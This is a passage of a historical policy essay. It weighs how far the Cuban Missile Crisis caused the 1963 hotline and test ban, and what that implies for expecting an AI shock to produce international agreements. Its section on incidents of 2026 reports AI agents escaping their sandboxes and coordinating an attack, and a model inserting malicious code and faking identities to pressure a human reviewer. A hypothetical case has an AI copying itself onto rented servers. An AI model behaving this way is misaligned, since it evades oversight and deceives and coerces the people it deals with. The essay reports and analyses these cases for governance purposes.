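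The crisis may have contributed to Khrushchev's removal. Kahan and Long list both the failure in Cuba and his refusal to spend more on defence among the main reasons for his fall. If so, Cuba weakened the one man who was holding the programme back. The crisis could plausibly have contributed to the build-up in this way, but only indirectly, and his successors would have inherited the same imbalance and the same generals if he had fallen for other reasons.

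The crisis explains still less about what happened later in the decade, when each government was reacting to the other's newest programmes. By April 1965 Soviet leaders had just decided to keep competing in missile numbers, though McNamara told an interviewer that month that they had decided "they have lost the quantitative race". As the new Soviet missiles appeared, the United States ordered Minuteman III and Poseidon, missiles that carried several warheads each, and in 1967 it announced a limited missile defence. Kahan and Long suggest that Soviet planners then kept building past parity partly because they feared that these weapons together would leave them unable to retaliate, and partly because of bureaucratic interests at home.

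Much as with the treaty, the crisis probably brought forward a build-up that was likely in any case, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. Moscow had a motive for the build-up before October 1962 and had already ordered some of the missiles. The crisis strengthened that motive and removed an alternative.

### An agreement and an arms race

The crisis could have contributed to both the treaty and the build-up, because Soviet leaders could have wanted both to avoid another confrontation and to be stronger if one came. The hotline and a calmer relationship with Washington served the first aim, and new missiles served the second.

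The test ban treaty did not limit missiles, so Soviet leaders could sign it and continue their build-up. A treaty that capped ICBMs in 1963 would have preserved the American lead, and a Soviet leader who had learned from Cuba that inferiority was dangerous could not have signed it. If Soviet leaders did draw that lesson, the test ban was acceptable to them partly because it did not limit missiles.

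Kahan and Long go further and argue that Khrushchev was genuinely interested in controlling nuclear arms, but also wanted détente to gain time for his missile programmes while slowing the American ones. They inferred this second motive from his behaviour, without access to Soviet records, and it fits poorly with his reluctance to pay for a large deployment. It would better fit his successors, who continued détente while building up their missile forces.

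The build-up also affects how much credit the crisis deserves for arms control. Moscow refused to discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had reached parity, and talks did not open until November 1969. The agreements of May 1972 strictly limited missile defences, but they capped offensive missiles at a high number and did not restrict multiple warheads. Kahan and Long believe that by then the two countries had missed many chances for more effective limits. To the extent that the crisis hardened the Soviet insistence on parity, it may have delayed an agreement on the missiles themselves, even though it made a test ban easier in 1963. But the build-up may instead have made an agreement on missiles possible, because a Soviet government that still had only a quarter as many ICBMs as the United States might never have agreed to limit them.

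## Whether there would have been a test ban without the crisis

The claim that the test ban needed the missile crisis is a claim about what would have happened in 1963 without the crisis. No document records that, but historians can still use evidence to assess it. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, argues that the only way to test whether something was a necessary condition is to consider what would have happened without it.

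### Rules for imagining another past

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 1996) set out the first systematic rules for counterfactual arguments, which others have since revised. A historian should change as little of the real past as possible, because each further change makes people's behaviour harder to predict. The altered decision should be one that somebody could have made, and preferably one that they considered. Each step from the change to the outcome needs its own support. The historian also has to ask what else would have changed, and whether later events would have led to the same outcome anyway.

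*What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) gives an example of why the side effects matter. If Richard Nixon had beaten Kennedy in 1960, he might well have bombed the missile sites in Cuba instead of blockading the island. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs landing, the April 1961 attempt to overthrow Castro. Castro would then have fallen, and Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to arm.

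A long chain of events is also unlikely even when each step is plausible. Lebow points out that five steps, each with an even chance, have only a 3 percent chance of all happening. This low probability does not make the real outcome inevitable, since any particular future looks improbable in advance.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent end became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw much more room for chance when answering the second. Someone who imagines a 1963 without the crisis is therefore likely to see more ways events could have gone than someone who only explains what happened.

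### If Khrushchev had never sent the missiles

The smallest change that would have avoided the crisis is a different Soviet decision in the spring of 1962. According to Garthoff, Khrushchev recalled that he thought of sending missiles during a visit to Bulgaria in May, and that the Soviet leadership discussed the idea several times before agreeing. If his colleagues had talked him out of it, he would still have been short of long-range missiles, and the Western garrisons would still have been in Berlin.

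What would have happened over Berlin is the hardest part to predict. If Wettig is right that Khrushchev meant to use the missiles to reopen the question in November 1962, without them he would have had no new means of pressure. The Wall had also already stopped the flight of East Germans, so more harassment on the access routes, without a showdown, is plausible. Such harassment need not have prevented a treaty, because Soviet authorities did harass air traffic to Berlin in spring 1963 while the test-ban talks went on. A full confrontation probably would have prevented one, but how likely that was is guesswork.

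There could also have been a different crisis over Cuba. Kennedy made his promise not to invade Cuba only as part of the October settlement. Lebow reports that Khrushchev believed Kennedy was preparing an invasion, and sent the missiles secretly because he expected the American navy to stop an open shipment. Whether Kennedy would have invaded if there had been no missiles is also guesswork.

There is good evidence for how nuclear testing would have proceeded without the crisis. Both countries had begun their test series before October 1962 and would have finished them late that year. The Americans could not have started another series in the atmosphere until the summer of 1964, so for about eighteen months Kennedy could have signed a treaty without interrupting one. Khrushchev could have done so too, unless he had begun the new round that American officials expected in 1963. He plausibly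 would have held off, since he later said that his scientists had done enough.

There is also good evidence that the Soviet quarrel with China would have continued without the crisis, since its main causes were older. Without the charge that Khrushchev had surrendered over Cuba, the open break might plausibly have come some months later, but that delay is impossible to measure.

Khrushchev and Kennedy would almost certainly have kept writing to each other about inspections, since Kennedy's letter of 8 October needed a reply. Khrushchev might plausibly have revived his offer of two or three visits a year, because he had withdrawn it only eleven months earlier. There is good evidence that the talks would then have deadlocked, since the Senate's doubts and Soviet secrecy both predated the crisis. An attempt to rescue the talks through envoys is also plausible, because Macmillan had offered to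 step in personally as early as February 1962.

The crucial next step is for Khrushchev to drop his demand for a pause in underground tests. Without the crisis, he would have had no retreat to make up for, but he would still have had three of the four motives that had clearly grown by July 1963: finished tests, failed inspection talks and a worsening quarrel with China. It is therefore only plausible that he would have dropped the demand.

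Without the crisis, Kennedy would not have had the jump in popularity that followed it, but he had lost that gain anyway by the time the Senate voted. The treaty passed with 80 votes, 14 more than it needed. However, Republicans would still have been calling him timid over Cuba, and the Joint Chiefs might have demanded more in return for their endorsement. The Senate could plausibly still have approved the treaty, but by a smaller margin.

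If the talks had run into 1964, they would have overlapped with an American election and, on 16 October, China's first nuclear test. There is good reason to think the test would still have happened then, because the Chinese programme did not depend on Cuba, and it would have removed one of Kennedy's reasons for wanting a treaty. We can only guess whether Khrushchev would have stayed in power longer without the failure in Cuba, or whether Kennedy would have been in Dallas on 22 November 1963.

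To illustrate with invented numbers, if Berlin had an 80 percent chance of staying quiet enough, Moscow an 80 percent chance of holding no new test series, Khrushchev a 70 percent chance of then dropping the pause, and the Senate a 90 percent chance of approving, the chance of all four would be about 40 percent. There were other routes to a treaty, such as a private understanding about restraint underground or a deal after one more round of tests, so a partial ban by the end of 1964 looks about as likely as not.

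### If the missiles had gone home quietly

In another counterfactual, Khrushchev sends the missiles, but Kennedy makes him remove them before the public learns of them. Kennedy would have made this demand privately in the six days between discovering the sites and his television broadcast. That was possible. According to The New York Review of Books, he told the Soviet leadership, senior congressmen and the main NATO allies of his intentions before the broadcast.

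Kennedy's earlier warning made it harder for him to avoid a confrontation over the missiles. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers on 16 October, in a passage that the Arms Control Association quotes. Since he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger. A private demand to remove the missiles would have given Soviet crews more time to prepare them. Kennedy would also have had to keep the secret for weeks, while Senator Keating and others were looking for exactly such weapons. A scenario that starts with a private demand is therefore less likely than the one in which Khrushchev decides in May not to send the missiles.

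Khrushchev would plausibly have given way, since he began to pull back almost immediately after the broadcast. But by then Kennedy had committed himself publicly, and Khrushchev might have read a private letter as an invitation to bargain.

If Khrushchev had quietly withdrawn the missiles, he would have lost his leverage over Berlin but avoided a public retreat. Beijing could have accused him of capitulation only if Castro had revealed the withdrawal. Khrushchev would therefore have needed a success with the West less, and that need was the strongest link between Cuba and his change of mind in 1963. He and Kennedy would also have been less frightened, because the worst moments came after 22 October: the downed U-2, the American plane over Chukotka and the two contradictory letters.

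Kennedy might have been worse off than if the missiles had never left the Soviet Union. He would have known that Soviet officials had deceived him, and he would have had no public victory to protect him when he negotiated with them. If the story had leaked, Republicans would have accused him of hiding Soviet missiles from voters just before the November elections.

| | Missiles never sent | Missiles withdrawn quietly |
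|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Harassment but no showdown (plausible) | Much the same, with Khrushchev more cautious (plausible) |
| Test series of 1962 | End late in the year (well supported) | End late in the year (well supported) |
| Quarrel with China | Continues, perhaps more slowly (well supported; the pace is plausible) | The same, unless Castro talks (well supported; the effect of a leak is guesswork) |
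| Inspection talks | Fail over numbers (well supported) | Fail over numbers (well supported) |
| Kennedy's standing | Close to its level before October (plausible) | The same, or badly damaged by a leak (guesswork) |
| Hotline by the end of 1964 | Unlikely (plausible) | Possible, if the private exchange had been slow (guesswork) |
| Partial test ban by the end of 1964 | About an even chance (plausible) | Similar or slightly lower (guesswork) |
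| Declaration on orbital weapons | Likely (plausible) | Likely (plausible) |

The hotline depended more on the public crisis than the test ban did. The quiet withdrawal also suggests that a private scare would have contributed little to the treaty unless it had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev almost as badly as the real crisis did.

Both scenarios leave out the possibility of war. Lebow argues in *Facing Nuclear War* (2023) that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than most people assume, and Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. If a treaty was 60 percent likely once the crisis had ended safely, then Kennedy's estimate implies that, before October, the chance of a crisis leading to a treaty was only 30 to 40 percent. That is no better than the rough figure for a world without missiles in Cuba. The crisis may have helped the treaty along after everyone survived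 it, but a supporter of a test ban had no good reason to hope for a crisis in September 1962.

### The moratorium of 1958

Levy recommends checking an imagined case against similar real ones. The closest real case to a test ban without a missile crisis is the 1958 testing moratorium. On 22 August, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests. Burr and Montford describe two arguments his advisers considered that year, neither of which depended on having recently come close to nuclear war. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by December. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked whether further improvements were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

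The moratorium also held through a crisis over Berlin. In November 1958, a few weeks after testing stopped, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave the city. The dispute was still unresolved when Macmillan flew to Washington the following March, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 shows that the superpowers could restrain their testing without a crisis like Cuba, but not that they could have made the restraint permanent. A moratorium is easier to agree on than a treaty because it needs no ratification and any party can end it at any time.

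### The Berlin crisis of 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna and renewed his demand for a German peace treaty. If the West refused to sign, he said, he would make a treaty with East Germany alone. The Western powers would then lose their occupation rights in Berlin and have to ask the East Germans for passage. At the same meeting Kennedy mentioned that American scientists wanted to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev answered that if the Americans began, his country would follow.

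In July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists at the Kremlin that testing would resume. When Sakharov objected, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to Sakharov.space.

On 26 July Khrushchev discussed both subjects with John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. According to the Soviet record at the Wilson Center, he said he would sign the peace treaty even if Washington threatened war. He also said that his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb, which would require test explosions, and that he had told them the Americans might start testing "and thereby help us".

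On 8 August Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, but Kennedy gave no order to resume them. East Germany closed the border in Berlin on 13 August. At the end of the month Moscow announced that it would test, and its first explosion followed on 1 September.

American intelligence analysts explained the decision a week later, in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). Soviet designers had gone almost three years without a test and above all wanted data for missile defence. Workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. The analysts thought that these military needs had created pressure to test, and that the Berlin crisis had prompted the decision. Moscow had already displayed new aircraft, suspended troop cuts and raised its defence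 budget without changing the West's position, and nuclear tests were a stronger threat. The analysts believed that Khrushchev wanted to frighten neutral governments, and some Western ones, into pressing Kennedy for concessions.

Khrushchev said much the same to Nehru, who had come to Moscow from a conference of non-aligned states in Belgrade. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), dated 6 September, he said that the West had answered his peace treaty with threats of war, so he had to either capitulate or demonstrate Soviet might. He admitted that the tests made it harder for Kennedy to compromise without looking intimidated, and asked the neutral countries to put pressure on Washington.

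The next day Khrushchev gave Nehru reasons that had little to do with Berlin. He said that France was still testing, that the inspectors the West wanted would be spies, and that a ban would act as "a sleeping pill" on the public while governments went on making bombs. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) also records a story he told about 1943, when he and his staff lived for several days in a dugout near Kursk before learning that there were mines under the floor. He said the whole world now lived like that, on top of its own atomic bombs, and concluded that the Soviet Union had to keep testing until everyone disarmed.

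That conversation fits poorly with the catalyst account, because Khrushchev vividly described the danger in the middle of a crisis and used it as an argument for more explosions. Opinion abroad did not stop him either. Time reported that many Africans and Asians were shocked, including a Nigerian trade unionist who remembered Soviet support for protests against French tests in the Sahara.

### Why one crisis ended restraint and the other preceded it

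In September 1961 the confrontation was still going on and Khrushchev hoped to win it, so frightening people was useful to him. By the summer of 1963 he had tried a much bigger threat in Cuba and lost. The testing moratorium had also left Soviet designers with a long list of experiments by 1961, and they had worked through much of it by the end of 1962.

Khrushchev could have had an atmospheric ban without inspectors in September 1961, so Western terms do not explain why he accepted one only in 1963. CNA attributes the end of the testing moratorium to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition between the two sides for public opinion. All three existed before the Berlin crisis peaked.

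Someone who believes the Cuban crisis helped bring about the test ban can answer that Berlin in 1961 never brought the leaders as close to nuclear war, and so didn't shock them as much. That is a fair objection, and the two crises differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle it. But it narrows the claim considerably, because a crisis would then favour restraint only if it were terrifying, it had ended, and neither side urgently needed to test nuclear weapons.

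### A verdict for each agreement

| Agreement | Was the crisis necessary? | Effect on timing | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Probably, for a link by the end of 1964 | Large | Small |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Not shown | Moderate; the crisis probably brought it forward | Almost none |
| Resolution 1884 | Probably not | Small and uncertain | None |

The conclusion about the hotline depends on Moscow's decision to accept the link separately from general disarmament. A Soviet instruction from before 22 October 1962 to accept it separately would overturn the findings that the crisis was necessary for the hotline and affected its timing. Both governments had proposed a link before the crisis, but neither had settled what kind of machine to use. A document from the winter of 1962–63 that traced the choice of written messages to the October letters would be evidence that the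 crisis had more influence on the hotline's design.

The most useful discovery about the treaty would be an order cancelling a Soviet test series planned for 1963 because of the crisis. New atmospheric tests might have ruined the chances of a ban that year, so such an order would make the crisis look close to necessary. A Soviet plan from the summer of 1962 to accept the Western draft once the tests then under way were over would indicate that the crisis had little influence even on the treaty's timing. The conclusion about the treaty's content would change only if a record showed that negotiators altered a clause because of the crisis.

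Khrushchev may have explained his new position on testing to an ally, as he did with the missile crisis. On 30 October 1962, two days after he backed down, he gave the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný an account of the crisis, which the Cold War International History Project (2024) has published. He announced his new position on testing in East Berlin, so the East German archives are a natural place to look for a record of a similar conversation from July 1963.

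If a Soviet Foreign Ministry paper attributed Moscow's change of position on orbital weapons to the missile crisis, the conclusion about timing would have to be stronger, and the one about necessity might have to be too. If the paper gave Soviet spy satellites as the reason, the crisis would have had almost nothing to do with the resolution. The conclusion about the resolution's content is the most secure, because Kennedy approved the declaration before the crisis, and only proof that his order was misdated could change that.

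## What 1963 implies for expecting an AI shock to bring about an agreement

Many people who want international limits on advanced AI think governments will accept them only after something frightening happens, and some think a frightening event would be enough. The Cuban Missile Crisis gives both beliefs less support than it seems to. The hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within a year, but the crisis's only clear effect was on the hotline's timing, and its part in the treaty is much less certain.

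### Who expects a shock to work

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told NDTV in 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident would make world leaders act. He said the head of a leading AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". The executive came close to saying outright that a shock would be enough, though the remark is second-hand and its source is unnamed.

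Others argue only that a shock is necessary. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis because the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

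Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises and do not expect a crisis alone to be enough to bring about an agreement. The financial crash of 2008 led to new international banking rules because it hit all the major economies at once and they already had institutions that could respond. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It changed how Britain handles such attacks but produced little international governance, since no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet governments argued over where it came from and whom to blame, and created hardly any lasting institutions.

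*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), from the companion website to a book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), disputes that a useful shock will come. It argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster people survived would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist had misused that system, companies could blame the terrorist or argue that a smarter AI would have refused to help. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash finds even the Chatham House view too optimistic. He fears that companies would continue to compete for profit, and the United States and China for power, even after a catastrophe.

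Several writers on AI cite the Cuban crisis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* states that effective nuclear treaties emerged only after that near-miss and two decades of escalation. That is true of the treaties, but the 1958 moratorium began without a comparable scare. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes Kennedy's estimate that the risk of war was at least one in three. Finke argues that such strong beliefs about the danger led states to accept burdensome verification, including international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But those inspections were compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons, and nine months after going through the crisis himself, Khrushchev refused to admit a single inspector.

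### What each explanation of 1963 predicts

If the crisis was decisive, an AI shock could bring about an agreement that nobody had prepared. The hotline is the closest example, although both governments had proposed a link before the crisis. It suggests that the first agreement after an AI shock would be about communication, which requires governments to give up little and which the shock would probably have shown to be inadequate. Similarly, within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted conventions on warning and helping one another in a nuclear emergency. A similar AI agreement might oblige a government to tell others when a dangerous system had escaped from its developer, but it would not restrict what anyone could build.

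The aftermath of Hiroshima is stronger evidence that fear alone is not enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States made a detailed proposal, the Baruch Plan, to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them describe the years after 1945 as a brief period in which governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The plan still failed, partly because Moscow saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and an arms race followed.

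If the existing draft was decisive in 1963, governments need treaty texts and ways of checking compliance before an AI shock comes. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties made of separate parts, so that negotiators can choose those that suit the crisis. Their example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The plan was ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

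A hypothetical case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) shows why verifying an agreement matters as much as wording it. An AI system escapes and copies itself onto rented servers. Governments delete every copy and conclude that something worse is coming. Washington and Beijing would both like to stop, but each worries that the other will race ahead. The shock has fully changed both governments' minds, but they still need a way to check on each other.

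In 1962 Washington and London drafted both a comprehensive test ban, which they preferred, and a partial ban as a fallback. The powers eventually signed the partial ban. An AI treaty that depends on intrusive inspection may also need a weaker fallback, prepared in advance. The risk is that governments will settle for the fallback too early, as Kennedy feared when senators called for a partial ban in the spring of 1963.

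If concern about China or Germany was decisive in 1963, a shared interest in restraining third parties matters more than fear. For AI, the obvious third parties are terrorists and states that are not yet close to the leaders. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. On this view, an AI-assisted attack by a small group would do more to bring about an agreement than an accident that either government could exploit against the other. Some caution is needed, because Kennedy and Khrushchev worried about different third parties, and Kennedy never got Soviet help against the Chinese bomb.

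If the treaty succeeded because the superpowers gave up little by signing it, an AI shock would probably lead to a narrow agreement that lets the main race continue. Finke considers a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train one AI system, and notes that AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. Such a limit would resemble the ban on atmospheric tests, after which the laboratories went on developing weapons through underground tests. It would be easiest to agree on if it were set above the computing power anyone planned to use, much as both superpowers had finished their atmospheric tests by the time they signed.

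The events of 1963 best support the prediction of a narrow agreement. The Cuban crisis met most of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues set for a productive shock. The danger was obvious, both superpowers were exposed to it, scientists had spent years studying how to detect nuclear tests, and diplomats already had a forum in Geneva. Even so, the governments failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban and signed a treaty that required little of either.

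### How AI differs from nuclear testing

In 1963 governments owned the weapons and ran the test programmes. Kennedy had to win over his generals and the Senate, but no American company could hold a nuclear test without him. Chesterman points out that private firms now decide what advanced AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Governments have some power over these firms, and Washington already restricts exports of the chips that AI needs. But a president who agreed to limit AI would be restraining some of the country's most valuable companies, whereas nobody profited from atmospheric tests. Wilkinson and colleagues cite figures of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States and $98 billion for expected investment in China in 2025.

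The danger over Cuba was also easy to attribute. Once Kennedy had shown photographs of the missiles, nobody could seriously dispute whose they were. If an AI system helped to shut down a power grid, investigators might have to decide whether it had malfunctioned, followed a criminal's instructions or carried out an attack for a foreign government. Much of the evidence would be in a company's private records. A government that suspected its rival might speed up its own AI programme, making an agreement less likely. The Berlin crisis of 1961 similarly set back arms control by helping to end the testing moratorium.

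The comparison depends most on whether each side can detect violations. Each side could check the partial test ban from far away with its own instruments. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the pictures do not show what its chips are computing. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its confidential models and training methods. This resembles the Soviet objection that inspectors would be spies. In this respect, an agreement to limit AI training looks more like the comprehensive test ban, which failed, than the partial one.

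The same difficulty could make a confrontation harder to end. Mikko, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, imagines a Chinese laboratory suddenly making AI progress that threatens other powers with permanent strategic defeat. Kennedy could watch the missiles leave Cuba, but it would be much harder to prove that a laboratory had stopped its work.

Negotiators may also have less time to reach an AI agreement. Nearly nine months passed between the end of the Cuban crisis and the initialling of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a nine-month negotiation could begin with the United States ahead and end with China level. Finke therefore suggests letting a party leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, compared with three in the 1963 treaty, because builders have completed a very large data centre in about four months.

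Some of the differences make an agreement easier. Training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and are hard to hide. An article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that the size of these operations makes monitoring possible, but that this could change within a few years as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient.

### The incidents of 2026

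In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from the closed environments where OpenAI was running them. The journalist Nick Bryant describes in *The Perfect Apocalypse* (2026) how they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Garton Ash adds that the agents had secretly coordinated the attack and called themselves a "swarm".

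Around the same time, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and gave it internet access. According to Garton Ash, the model tried to introduce malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure a human reviewer into approving it. He compares such AI agents to the agents of "a ruthless foreign power", because they will lie and bully to reach the goals they have been given.

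Companies responded first. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the real reason for the response was the evidence of what the models would do to reach a goal. He also reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, accused the companies of seeking a cartel and rules that suited them.

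Trump's own position shifted, but not steadily. On 14 September, within days of Amodei's proposal, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

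The American government also arranged to examine advanced models before their release. Chesterman attributes this to worries about cybersecurity, and notes that the scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified. A United Nations scientific panel on AI first met in July, but governments had agreed in 2024 to create it, so it was not a response to these incidents.

The two incidents were far less serious than the crisis of October 1962. They caused no known deaths, and no leader had to decide within days whether to go to war. They also involved American companies' models, so Beijing had little reason to feel that it shared the danger. The lack of a treaty by December is therefore almost no evidence of what a much larger shock would do. Trump's softer language is equally weak evidence that small shocks work, because it followed both the incidents and the companies' appeals, and the order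 of events does not show which influenced him. His condition about China does show that he was still thinking about rivalry even when he was most open to limits.

### Preparing before a shock

The case for preparing is that governments have little time to design anything once a crisis begins, and their attention soon moves elsewhere. In 1963 the negotiators in Moscow finished in eleven days because they already had a draft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. Governments could build it without agreeing now to use it, as long as they agreed that they might one day want to.

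*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an international AI agency that would support common safety tests and incident reporting, and that willing countries could start without the United States and China. The test ban offers limited encouragement for that plan. Support from non-aligned countries helped persuade the United States to offer a draft treaty for a partial ban in 1962, but there was no treaty until the Soviet Union wanted one.

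The strongest objection to preparing early is that governments may prepare for the wrong danger. Chesterman describes a dilemma first set out by the technology scholar David Collingridge. Rules are easy to make while a technology is young, but nobody yet knows what they should require. By the time the risks are clear, changing course is hard. The test-ban talks illustrate the first problem. Diplomats spent years arguing over the control posts that experts had designed in 1958, and the 1963 treaty used none of them. Early AI rules could fail in the same way, and Sacks's complaint points to the further risk that the companies best placed to help write them would do so in their own favour.

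This is a good argument against designing an elaborate control system now. It is weaker against short drafts, which take little effort to write and discard. The partial draft of August 1962 was one of these, and the treaty kept its main terms. The argument is also weaker against building the means to monitor large data centres. If dangerous systems later need far fewer chips, governments that waited for a shock might no longer be able to check whether anyone was keeping an agreement.
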